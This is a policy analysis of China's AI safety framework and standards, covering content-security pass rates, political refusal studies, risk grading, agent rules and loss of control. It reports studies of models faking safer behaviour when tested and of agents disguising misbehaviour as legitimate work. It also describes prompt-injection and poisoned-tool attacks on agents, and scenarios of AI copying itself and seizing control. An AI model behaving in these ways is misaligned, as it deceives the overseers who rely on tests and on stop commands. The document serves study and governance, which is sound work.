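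A text watermark can work through word choice. At each point in the text, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as preferred, and the model chooses preferred words slightly more often than it otherwise would, which readers don't notice. Someone who holds the key can then count the preferred words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, there should be about 100. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average, and the odds of it happening by chance are less than one in 10 million.

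These methods are ready to use, and China's labelling rules already require some of them. But they are easy to defeat, since a user can paraphrase the text and anyone running an open-weight model can switch the watermark off. Making watermarks that survive editing would need new research, and so would detecting AI-generated material that was never watermarked.

Tracing the end use of a system, as opposed to its output, relies on accounts and logs. A company could notice that over several weeks one customer has asked about toxic chemicals, laboratory equipment and ways to avoid customs, even though each question looked harmless. This requires surveillance of users, which is hard to reconcile with the privacy measures. TC260 listed both in version 1.0 without explaining how companies should balance them.

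### Sharing information about vulnerabilities

In 2024 TC260 called for a mechanism for developers and service providers to report and share information on weaknesses, threats and incidents. It also asked for emergency plans and drills, and told service providers to report incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the authorities. Version 2.0 added shared risk databases, according to Geopolitechs.

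Software companies have worked this way for decades. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company reproduces and repairs it, and the details become public once users have had time to update. The repair is the difficult step with AI models, because a jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and retraining a model to resist it may not stop a slightly different one.

The measure is mostly organisational, so the main question is who would run it. Tang Ning, a director of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told state television after the release of version 3.0 that industry bodies could pass incident reports and other shareable knowledge to customers and security companies. They could also publish collections of cases and bring both groups together to write standards. Companies might be more willing to report an embarrassing flaw to an industry body than to a regulator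 that can punish them.

### Defence against AI-enabled cyberattack

The weakest match between a risk and a remedy in Version 1.0 concerns cyberattacks. The risk is that criminals will use AI to find software flaws, crack passwords and write malicious code, but TC260's table pairs it with a mechanism that protects models from interference while they run. That mechanism would not stop a criminal from using a properly functioning model to attack a power company.

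By 2026 TC260 had a much clearer account of the problem. It says defences based on fixed rules and samples of past attacks may fail structurally, because AI lets attackers automate their work and adapt their tactics. It adds that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of cyber capabilities.

One alternative is software that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. If an accountant's login starts copying engineering files at three in the morning, the software can block it even though the attack matches no known sample. Another is to use AI agents to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. Companies already sell tools of both kinds, but defence against attacks that change tactics within minutes is an active research problem. It is also hard to separate from offence, because an agent's skill at finding flaws is equally useful for exploiting them.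 By contrast, better isolation and monitoring of agents is an engineering task that companies can work on now.

### Safeguards for open-weight models

Sheehan and Singer welcomed version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, but called its technical answer "unsatisfying". The drafters warned that a flaw in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. Their countermeasure was a single sentence calling for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models.

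The criticism is fair. Such an assessment might help a hospital that is about to adopt a faulty model, but it would do nothing about criminals, who retrain models deliberately and don't consider easily removed safeguards a flaw.

Version 3.0 answers part of the objection. In it, TC260 lists removable safeguards as an inherent risk, a problem the earlier measure missed. The interview that 华侨网 reposted mentions prohibitions for people who download open models, which also go beyond assessment, and China Daily reports that version 3.0 calls for stronger management of the open-source ecosystem. But these measures work only on people who can be identified and have a reason to obey. Making safeguards difficult to remove is a harder technical problem, and these public accounts of version 3.0 do not mention a method for it.

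Of the candidate countermeasures, data filtering is the best tested, judging by the results of O'Brien and colleagues. Developers can also simulate an attacker's retraining during training and favour weights that keep the safeguards in place, though attackers have often found ways round such defences. In a staged release, selected users try the model before its weights become public, which gives testers time to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still withdraw it. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026.

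The remaining option is to keep the weights of the most dangerous models private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, recommends a tiered approach in which developers release a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Chinese officials may move in a similar direction by introducing "tiered governance" (分级管理). So far they have allowed developers to release the weights of frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* takes the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as a sign that officials found the danger tolerable.

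### Which directions grew

| Direction | Version 1.0 (2024) | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | One countermeasure and a separate call for research | Still among the technical measures in 2.0 |
| Robustness | Part of one sentence on secure development | 2.0 named adversarial training |
| Safety alignment | One guideline for developers | 3.0 lists weak alignment in training as a risk |
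| Data provenance | General advice on lawful, accurate data | 3.0 adds missing records and poisoned document libraries |
| Weapons material | One sentence on exclusion | Almost the same sentence in 2.0, with a new warning about retrieval |
| Unlearning | Only general rules on deleting data | 3.0 names information that a model has not "forgotten" |
| Watermarks | Labels for output | 2.0 named watermarks |
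| Vulnerability sharing | A reporting and sharing mechanism | 2.0 added shared risk databases |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | A poorly matched measure on tampering | 3.0 has a separate group of three risks |
| Open-weight models | General protections for models that others reuse | One sentence in 2.0; removable safeguards and rules for users in 3.0 |

Geopolitechs cites the ability to restore an earlier version of a model as an example of the greater detail in version 2.0, but TC260 had already asked for this ability in commercial products in 2024. Version 2.0 also named kill switches, which belong with the measures on human control.

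### Research and talent

TC260 lists research and training under governance measures (section 5 of version 1.0 and section 4 of version 3.0). In version 1.0, TC260 called for organised research on the transparency and trustworthiness of AI decisions and on ways to correct their errors. This research was to draw on machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction. Explainability was the only technical direction with its own research measure.

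TC260 also wanted AI safety education to develop alongside AI as an academic discipline. Schools and research institutions were to train more people to design, develop and govern safe AI, and the state was to support top specialists in basic and frontier fields. TC260 singled out self-driving vehicles, healthcare, brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces as areas that needed more talent. It did not list large language models, although ChatGPT had been public for almost two years.

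Other measures could create work for researchers indirectly. In version 1.0, TC260 promoted high-quality datasets, open-source technology and the joint development of chips and software. Version 2.0 called for a system of AI safety assessment. Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature in China and elsewhere, so a credible assessment system would need much basic research.

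In version 3.0, TC260 reduced the ten headings for governance measures to five, and neither explainability research nor talent still has its own heading. The closest heading covers raising the capacity for AI safety governance. TC260 has no research budget to distribute, and the talent measure in version 1.0 set no student numbers or deadline and assigned no ministry to carry it out.

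## Content security as a branch of AI safety research

The Framework's countermeasures are voluntary, but a Chinese company must show the CAC that a chatbot's answers are acceptable before opening it to the public. Content security means meeting this requirement by keeping illegal or politically unacceptable material out of training data and model output. Many developers have had to do some of this work. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with the CAC, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

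Western developers do similar work under the name of harmlessness training. Chinese and Western developers both collect bad requests, write good responses, train the model on them and test the result. But an American company writes its own policy on what is harmful, mainly about injury to people, while a Chinese company has to follow the state's list, which also covers harm to the state.

A Chinese AI company and a foreign one would both train a model to refuse to write scam messages aimed at pensioners, abuse aimed at a colleague, or job advertisements that exclude women, but only the Chinese company has to worry about its model writing a leaflet that calls for multi-party elections.

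### The 31 risks

The state's list is in an appendix to the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Overlap with Western practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image; also terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography | Partial |
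| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | Large |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | Large |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, reputation, privacy | Large |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | Large |

Most of the 31 risks would look ordinary to a Western developer. The political risks are in the group on core socialist values, alongside terrorism and pornography, so a model's score for that group doesn't show which kind of material it handles well.

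The standard describes political risks broadly, and test questions show how developers might interpret them. The China Media Project examined a sample set of questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies helped to write. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and classifies both Taiwan's democratisation and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity".

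### How the rules become a technical problem

The standard turns these categories into pass rates, which give engineers something to aim for.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" material |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
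| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. They update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

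The limit on wrongful refusals makes the task much harder. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics will fail. The developer has to train it to give acceptable answers.

These thresholds come from TC260's 2024 document of the same name. It also contained a passage instructing companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The national standard drops this passage and adds a requirement to check models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

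### A worked example

Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000. Reviewers find at least one of the 31 risks in 60 of the answers, so the model scores 94% and passes that test. It also passes the refusal test by refusing 288 (96%) of the 300 questions that it should refuse. But the model fails overall because it refuses 21 (7%) of the 300 questions that it should answer, including several on the history of ethnic minorities.

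The company retrains the model on acceptable answers to such questions. Wrongful refusals fall to 12, or 4%, but the model also becomes more willing to answer in general. It now refuses only 282 of the questions it should refuse, three short of the required 285. Training it further to answer or to refuse will improve one result and worsen the other unless it learns to distinguish the two sets of questions more precisely. Western developers have the same problem when a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process.

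A model can also pass while failing completely on one risk, because the thresholds apply to the average. If the general bank has the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism and extremism, about 25 would appear in the sample. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score 97.5%. Similarly, the refusal test could include as few as 12 questions on terrorism, and a model that answered all of them instead of refusing could still score 96%.

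### The research this draws in

**Classifiers.** Keyword filters need little computing power but are easy to evade. Chinese internet users write "May 35" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. *CHILLGuard* (2026) trains a classifier to catch such disguises, using harmful examples rewritten with homophones, abbreviations, historical allusions and sarcastic praise.

**Refusal training.** According to AI Safety in China, a companion standard on data annotation sets a minimum of 200 training examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. A human reviewer has to approve each safety example.

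*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) introduced CNSafe, a benchmark built on the standard's five groups. *ABench* (2026) tests models on 16 core values with adversarial questions. Its China-specific items cover subjects such as "whole-process people's democracy" and the spirit of Lei Feng, a soldier whom the party holds up as a model of selflessness.

**Curated corpora.** *CValues* (2023) released 145,000 prompts, each with a good and a bad response, which developers can use for preference training. *C-VARC* (2025) is a collection of Chinese value rules for aligning models, sorted into national, societal and personal values.

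Much of this work would be useful to any safety team. To recognise sarcasm about officials, a classifier must detect meaning that differs from the literal wording, and the same is true for disguised malware requests.

### Measurements of political refusal

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

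The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and the version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the 2023 regulation took effect. Both facts suggest that regulation is a cause, although Pan and Xu say their study design cannot prove it. Three of their four Chinese models also date from 2023.

A high refusal rate could just mean that a model is cautious. To check this, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a prompt and seeing whether refusals fall. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a tighter test on newer models. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29%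 of those set in an invented place. Four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others.

The Chinese models also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion (60% against 33%). They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise support for the government. This fits the standard, which mainly targets services with the capacity for "social mobilization". But the models also refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government, even though three of them usually distinguished criticism from organising when asked to classify the same requests.

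Those figures are for English prompts. In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank to about 20 percentage points, but the models deflected in 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English. For instance, they sent users to official channels or hedged so heavily that the answer was little help. The limit on wrongful refusals may encourage this, since a deflection doesn't look like a refusal.

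Some content controls can operate outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that kind of filter, but the model keeps what it learned in training. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some models Japanese companies had built by retraining Chinese ones still followed the Chinese political line.

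Slant can also enter through training data without any developer intending it. According to a *Nature* paper described by Fortune (2026), several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

American models can still do well on a Chinese compliance test. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. Claude 4.5 complied 98.3% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen3 98.0% and GPT-5.1 95.7%. Many of the questions concern ordinary harms and a model can comply by refusing, so these results are consistent with the refusal studies. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on core socialist values and the Chinese constitution, and narrower on commercial matters.

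### Whether content security crowds out other safety research

Critics make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that content security serves censorship. Remler (2026) calls China's AI governance framework "an instrument of political control" in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. The sample questions and the experiment by Liu and colleagues strongly support this claim for the political part of the list, but the claim poorly describes the rules on privacy or medical advice.

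The second claim is that this work takes people and money away from more serious dangers. The removal of the passage on weapons and deception supports this claim, because a company can now meet the standard without testing for either. Remler also cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, and CAICT's tests found that open-weight Chinese models often help with attack code. Chinese developers have evidently put more effort into making models refuse some kinds of requests than others.

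But weak safeguards against cyberattack could also result from small safety budgets or rushed releases. No study appears to have measured how developers divide their safety staff or spending between political content and other risks. The required work, a few thousand questions and training examples, is also modest for a large company, though it may be harder for a start-up. In the final version of the annotation standard, the minimum share of safety examples fell from 30% to 3%, according to AI Safety in China. The evidence that work on political content crowds out other safety work is therefore much weaker than the evidence of censorship.

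Others think the same testing and filing requirements could be used against weapons and cyber misuse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that regulators who can make companies test for 31 content risks could also make them test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Regulators could enforce such tests through the filing requirement, but the removal of the weapons passage shows that they will not necessarily do so.

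There is better evidence that skills carry over. Yang Min, a dean at Fudan University, led a study of "evaluation faking", in which models behave more safely when they recognise a test. More capable models did this more often. He appears to be the Yang Min listed as a main drafter of the standard, and Fudan is one of the drafting organisations. CAICT's benchmark likewise covers content and frontier risks.

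The pass marks would not carry over so easily. A 90% average may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but one working recipe for a nerve agent could be a disaster. Graders would also need different expertise. For example, Cui and colleagues used a question about how someone could deliberately induce a health crisis to affect social order. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 answered with a staged analysis drawing on crisis communication and group psychology. The legal expert reviewing the case found it "hard to say" whether the answer broke the rules, and the notes drawn from that review list the fact that it named no real country or government as a point in its favour. A biosecurity expert would want to know whether the answer helped anyone cause an outbreak.

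## Risk grading, AI agents and the step from Framework to standards

Regulators need a way to grade the risk of AI systems before they can require stricter tests for the more dangerous ones. TC260 proposed a grading method in version 2.0 of the Framework and is now turning it into a national standard. Agents are harder to grade because their risk depends on what their owners let them do as well as on how capable the underlying model is.

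### The grading rule

Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems, according to SESEC. In version 2.0, TC260 based the grade on an application's use scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. TC260 kept the rule in version 3.0, where assessors are to grade a risk before choosing countermeasures to match. The Chinese wording presents the three factors as examples, so an assessor could add others.

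On 15 July 2026 TC260 published a draft national standard for grading AI applications. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) lists five levels, which appear to be the same as those in version 2.0, translated differently.

| Level | Version 2.0 (SESEC's English) | Draft standard (China Briefing's English) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low |
| 2 | Moderate | General |
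| 3 | Considerable | Relatively serious |
| 4 | Major | Major |
| 5 | Extremely serious | Extraordinarily major |

A higher risk level calls for stricter measures, but SESEC's summary of version 2.0 lists no specific duties for any of the five levels. The clearest consequences are in guidelines on AI agents that three government agencies issued in May 2026. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Because these guidelines are organized by sector, they do not establish which measures should apply to an application in the middle of the five-level scale.

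The draft standard is for developers and operators to use on their own applications. It has them work in roughly this order:

1. Describe the application by its scenario (such as finance or education), its task (such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control) and its capability and autonomy.
2. Identify its risks from lists in an appendix, which cover cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.
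3. Estimate how probable each risk is and how severe its effects would be.
4. Give the whole application the highest level that applies.

The attributes in the first step do not include scale of use, though scale still affects severity because a fault that reaches more people usually does more harm. The five lists of risks resemble the categories of version 1.0 more than those of version 3.0, which came out two months after the draft. A company that follows both the standard and the current Framework will therefore have to match one set of categories to the other.

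China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year may be an error for 2026, which would make the period exactly 60 days.

### Two cases

A university might launch a chatbot that answers questions about timetables and library hours, while a power company might give an agent control of a regional grid.

| Step | Campus chatbot | Power-grid agent |
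|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Education | Critical infrastructure |
| Task | Content generation | Autonomous control |
| Capability and autonomy | Answers questions and takes no actions | Plans and operates switches without asking |
| Scale | 20,000 students | 10 million residents |
| Main harm | A student misses an exam | Hospitals and homes lose power for days |
| Probability | Fairly high | Low, but hard to estimate |
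| Likely level | Low | Major or extremely serious |

The chatbot is easy to grade until the university connects it to student records. Giving the wrong library closing time is a trivial risk, but leaking counselling notes is not, and under the strictest-level rule that one risk sets the grade for the whole application. The university could avoid the higher grade by not giving the chatbot access to the notes, so the rule usefully encourages it to protect sensitive data.

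Scale is harder to judge. If a developer sells the same chatbot to a thousand universities with 20,000 users each, it has 20 million users. A flaw in the shared model could affect all of them at once, so the developer might reasonably assign the chatbot a higher risk level than any of the universities would. The grid agent has a dozen users, all engineers, but it could affect millions of people. "Application scale" could mean either number, though the number of people affected is the sensible one to use here.

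The power company could also argue for a lower grade by having an engineer approve every switching operation, which would turn autonomous control into decision support. That would be a real improvement if the engineer had time to think about each proposal. But an engineer who gets 500 proposals in a shift may approve nearly all of them unread, and the agent would then be in control in practice, even if the paperwork called it decision support.

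Assessors rely on judgement most when they estimate probability. Nobody has long experience of agents running power grids, so one expert might put the chance of a major blackout at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100,000. Choosing the strictest level doesn't resolve this disagreement, because assessors do so only after they have graded every risk. Developers and operators also have a reason to prefer the lower estimate if a higher grade means more work.

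A further difficulty is that TC260 grades applications, and a developer who publishes the weights of a general-purpose model may not know whether it will be used in a chatbot or a control room. Of the original three factors, an assessor could judge only the level of intelligence before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

### From guidance to standards

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | Version 1.0 of the Framework |
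| January 2025 | Draft AI Safety Standards System, a map of 24 standards |
| Spring 2025 | Finished standards on labelling and on generative AI services |
| 15 September 2025 | Version 2.0, with the grading rule |
| 22 September 2025 | Guidelines on responding to AI emergencies |
| 25 September 2025 | Call for experts to draft the grading standard |
| 20 March 2026 | AI safety working group, WG9 |
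| 4 April 2026 | Priority list for 2026 |
| 15 July 2026 | Draft grading standard |
| 14 September 2026 | Version 3.0 |

The January 2025 draft listed 24 standards, some existing and some planned. According to Concordia AI, those on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks were approved or in progress, while new standards were planned for loss of control, safety alignment, agents and guardrails (controls that block unsafe inputs or actions). TC260 proposed a guide to building guardrails as a remedy for loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

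The standards that TC260 and its partners finished that spring covered labels and chatbot content. Political priorities help explain why these topics came first, and so does the relative ease of testing them. A tester can check whether a video carries a label or whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, but a standard on loss of control needs a test that experts would accept as meaningful.

The industry ministry is also planning AI standards, which will be industry standards and so rank below national ones. In December 2024 it set up a committee for this work, which published a draft guide in March 2025 covering interpretability, risk classification and the safe use of agents. The committee aimed to finish the planned standards in two to three years, so many should appear in 2027 or early 2028.

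A week after version 2.0, TC260 released the guidelines on AI emergencies. They grade incidents after the fact by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Companies should set up response teams, hold drills and keep their test libraries up to date. They should also monitor a model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic, with automatic alerts. After an incident, they can suspend the service or retrain the model, and must report significant incidents to regulators, according to AI Safety in China. Most of these measures are adapted from ordinary cybersecurity. Monitoring parameters is less routine, because a company can easily detect that someone has altered a model's weights but may struggle to work out what the change does.

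Three days later, TC260 invited experts to help write the grading standard. The draft took almost ten months, and it still has to go through comments and approval.

### The AI safety working group

Until 2026, a TC260 group for emerging technologies handled most AI safety standards alongside other subjects such as quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 created a dedicated group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory. The four vice-chairs are:

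- Zhang Zhen, from the national computer emergency response team
- Wei Kai, from CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

An AI researcher is in charge, and the deputies come mainly from cybersecurity, policing and testing. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for work to get countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. A foreign regulator could accept a Chinese test only if both sides agreed on what it measures, so mutual recognition would require joint research on methods.

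TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, were more immediate:

- classification and grading of AI applications
- assessment of how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which AI behaves like a person
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

The list does not include alignment or loss of control by name, though both appear in the 2025 draft system, and work on agents and guardrails could cover parts of them. Concordia AI expected WG9 to update the Standards System, which still reflected version 1.0 of the Framework, and treated the timing of that update as a sign of how quickly the group would move. Concordia AI has joined WG9, so it is not an outside observer.

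TC260 has also used practice guides, which are quicker to write than national standards. It published one on the general principles of AI application security in January 2026 and another on ethics in May. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* describes the ethics guide as a reference that creates no new rules and is meant especially to help small and medium-sized companies. In July TC260 called for participants to write guides for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. These could settle some judgements that the grading rule leaves open, such as how to grade a system that recommends a drug dose.

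### AI agents

Chinese officials began paying closer attention to AI agents after one called OpenClaw spread rapidly through the country in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions had security risks. In March the national computer emergency response team described malicious plugins, cases in which the agent misunderstood its user, and web pages with hidden instructions that could cause OpenClaw to leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which received more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

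TC260 responded with a draft guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. The AI Industry Alliance tested cloud providers, which are easier to supervise than thousands of individual users. Thirteen companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February, and a national standard on agent security was already in preparation.

Three later documents take a broader view.

| Document | Risks | Measures |
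|---|---|---|
| TC260's report on agents, spring 2026 | 11 threats to perception, planning, memory and action, including data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread | Limits on behaviour and autonomy; ways to intervene; eight new standards |
| Joint guidelines, 8 May 2026 | Data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, system vulnerabilities, "operational loss of control" | Detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour; a final say for users; digital IDs |
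| Version 3.0 of the Framework, September 2026 | Misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, corrupted memory | An agent risk management framework; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

TC260's 90-page report is the most useful of the three for standards writers because it connects each threat to a part of the agent. For example, if an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the cause might be a forged invoice (perception), a poor plan, a false account number stored weeks earlier (memory) or a compromised payment tool (action), and each cause needs a different test.

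Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says that TC260 prioritized six of its eight proposed standards for work over one to two years. A basic security framework comes first. The proposals also cover testing and evaluation, connections between agents, groups of agents that work together, and the classification of agent applications. Concordia AI found that the report focused on near-term operational problems, but saw the measures on autonomy and intervention as a sign of some concern about losing human control.

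The joint guidelines carry more political weight because the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* argues that the guidelines mark the first time China has treated agents as a separate subject of governance and as future digital infrastructure, rather than as another use of language models. The guidelines also promote agents. City News Service counts 19 approved uses, including financial risk control, scientific research and robotics, and reports that the agencies encourage state bodies to buy agents.

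The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) highlights the instruction that developers get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and the principle that users keep the final decision. Both are sensible, but neither is precise enough to test. An agent may take hundreds of small steps to book a business trip, and the guidelines would defeat their own purpose if the user had to approve each one. A standard would have to specify which steps need approval, perhaps those that spend money or cannot be undone.

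The planned digital IDs would let investigators trace an action to a particular agent. This poses technical as well as administrative problems, because the IDs must be hard to steal or copy, and must still work when a company changes the underlying model or when one agent creates several others to share a task.

The agent risk management framework in Appendix 2 of version 3.0 fills nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading and two for the one on trustworthy AI. The main text also lists four agent risks. These cover mostly the same topics as the spring report, but identity and permissions now have their own heading. The fifth principle lists agents whose behaviour escapes control as a prominent risk. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with such risks.

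### How a standard creates demand for research

A guideline can require developers to make agents easy to interrupt without giving details. A standard with the same requirement has to specify what counts as an interruption, how quickly the agent must stop, and how many failures are acceptable. Testers then need a method that gives similar results in different laboratories. If no such method exists, the standard creates a reason to fund the development of one.

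If a standard allowed the grid agent to ignore at most one in 1,000 stop commands, testers who ran 3,000 independent trials without a failure could be about 95% confident that it met the limit. For a limit of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials. They can't run those trials on a live grid, so they need a simulator and evidence that the agent behaves the same way there as in the control room. If the agent recognises the simulation and behaves better there, even 300,000 successes would be weak evidence that it meets the limit on a real grid.

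CAICT has acknowledged that China still lacks good methods for many such tests. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state television that tests under version 3.0 should change in content and scope as the technology develops. Benchmarks would therefore need regular replacement.

Early tests show that methods borrowed from chatbots are not enough for agents. In the first quarter of 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices. They seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe tasks. A standard that covered only the content they produced would have missed this problem.

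Chinese researchers are already working on several of the missing pieces, as Concordia AI's survey of recent papers shows:

- **Realistic tests.** A team around Yang Min at Fudan University built AutoControl Arena, which creates test environments automatically. Files and tools run as real code, while a language model supplies the dialogue. Weaker agents did harm through incompetence, and stronger ones disguised their misbehaviour as legitimate work.
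- **Compromised tools.** The SkillJect attack hides malicious code in add-ons for coding agents. It succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for simple attempts to insert instructions.
- **Diagnosis.** Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG monitors an agent and identifies where a risk came from and how the agent failed. The lab also released a benchmark of 500 agent interactions checked by people.
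- **Recovery.** Tianjin University's AIR detects an incident, guides the agent through containing it, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at detection and at repair.

These projects closely match the measures in the joint guidelines, but the papers came out first, so the guidelines cannot have prompted them. OpenClaw and the spread of agents are more likely causes. The standards matter more for what happens next, because they could make one of several competing research tools the test that every company has to pass. Shanghai AI Lab is well placed in that competition because its director chairs WG9.

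Companies are also proposing their own measures. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out 55 metrics in four groups, to be tested through static checks, live operation and simulated attacks. Staff at the telecoms company China Mobile wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body that develops internet standards. The metrics are a useful start, but experts still have to show that a good score predicts safe behaviour.

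Before that evidence is available, standards writers can require measures that are easy to verify, such as an emergency plan, a log of the agent's actions or a named person in charge. TC260's emergency guidelines rely heavily on such measures, which are worth having. But a company can meet these requirements without knowing whether its agent will stop when told to, so a standard based mainly on them would create little demand for the harder research.

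## What the Chinese documents mean by loss of control

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is an everyday word that people use for a skidding car, a spreading fire or a crowd that the police can't contain. It shares a character with *kekong*, the word for "controllable" in the 2017 Plan, and means roughly the opposite. In AI policy, "loss of control" can refer to problems that call for different research, such as a broken robot, knowledge of nerve agents reaching terrorists, or a machine taking power from people.

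### The wording in three versions of the Framework

In version 1.0, TC260 described the most extreme case under the heading of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future. An AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. In its English text, TC260 wrote that "there is a risk" of this. The Straits Times reported that it "could not be ruled out", which is more cautious and closer to the Chinese.

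In version 2.0, TC260 kept the list and added a cause of loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the new passage, in which AI might undergo sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence and then begin acquiring resources and copying itself. TC260 also added a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Loss of control thus moved from the end of a list of ethical risks to the opening pages.

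TC260 wrote in the preface to version 3.0 that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation faster. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, had warned in July 2025 that this process could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

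A sudden leap would give little warning, so safeguards would have to be in place beforehand. But researchers can measure an acceleration as it happens, for instance by tracking how much of a laboratory's work AI does and how quickly new models arrive. If the first model took 12 months to develop and each later one took a quarter less time than the one before, the sixth would take less than three months. A regulator who needed three months to review each model would then start to fall behind.

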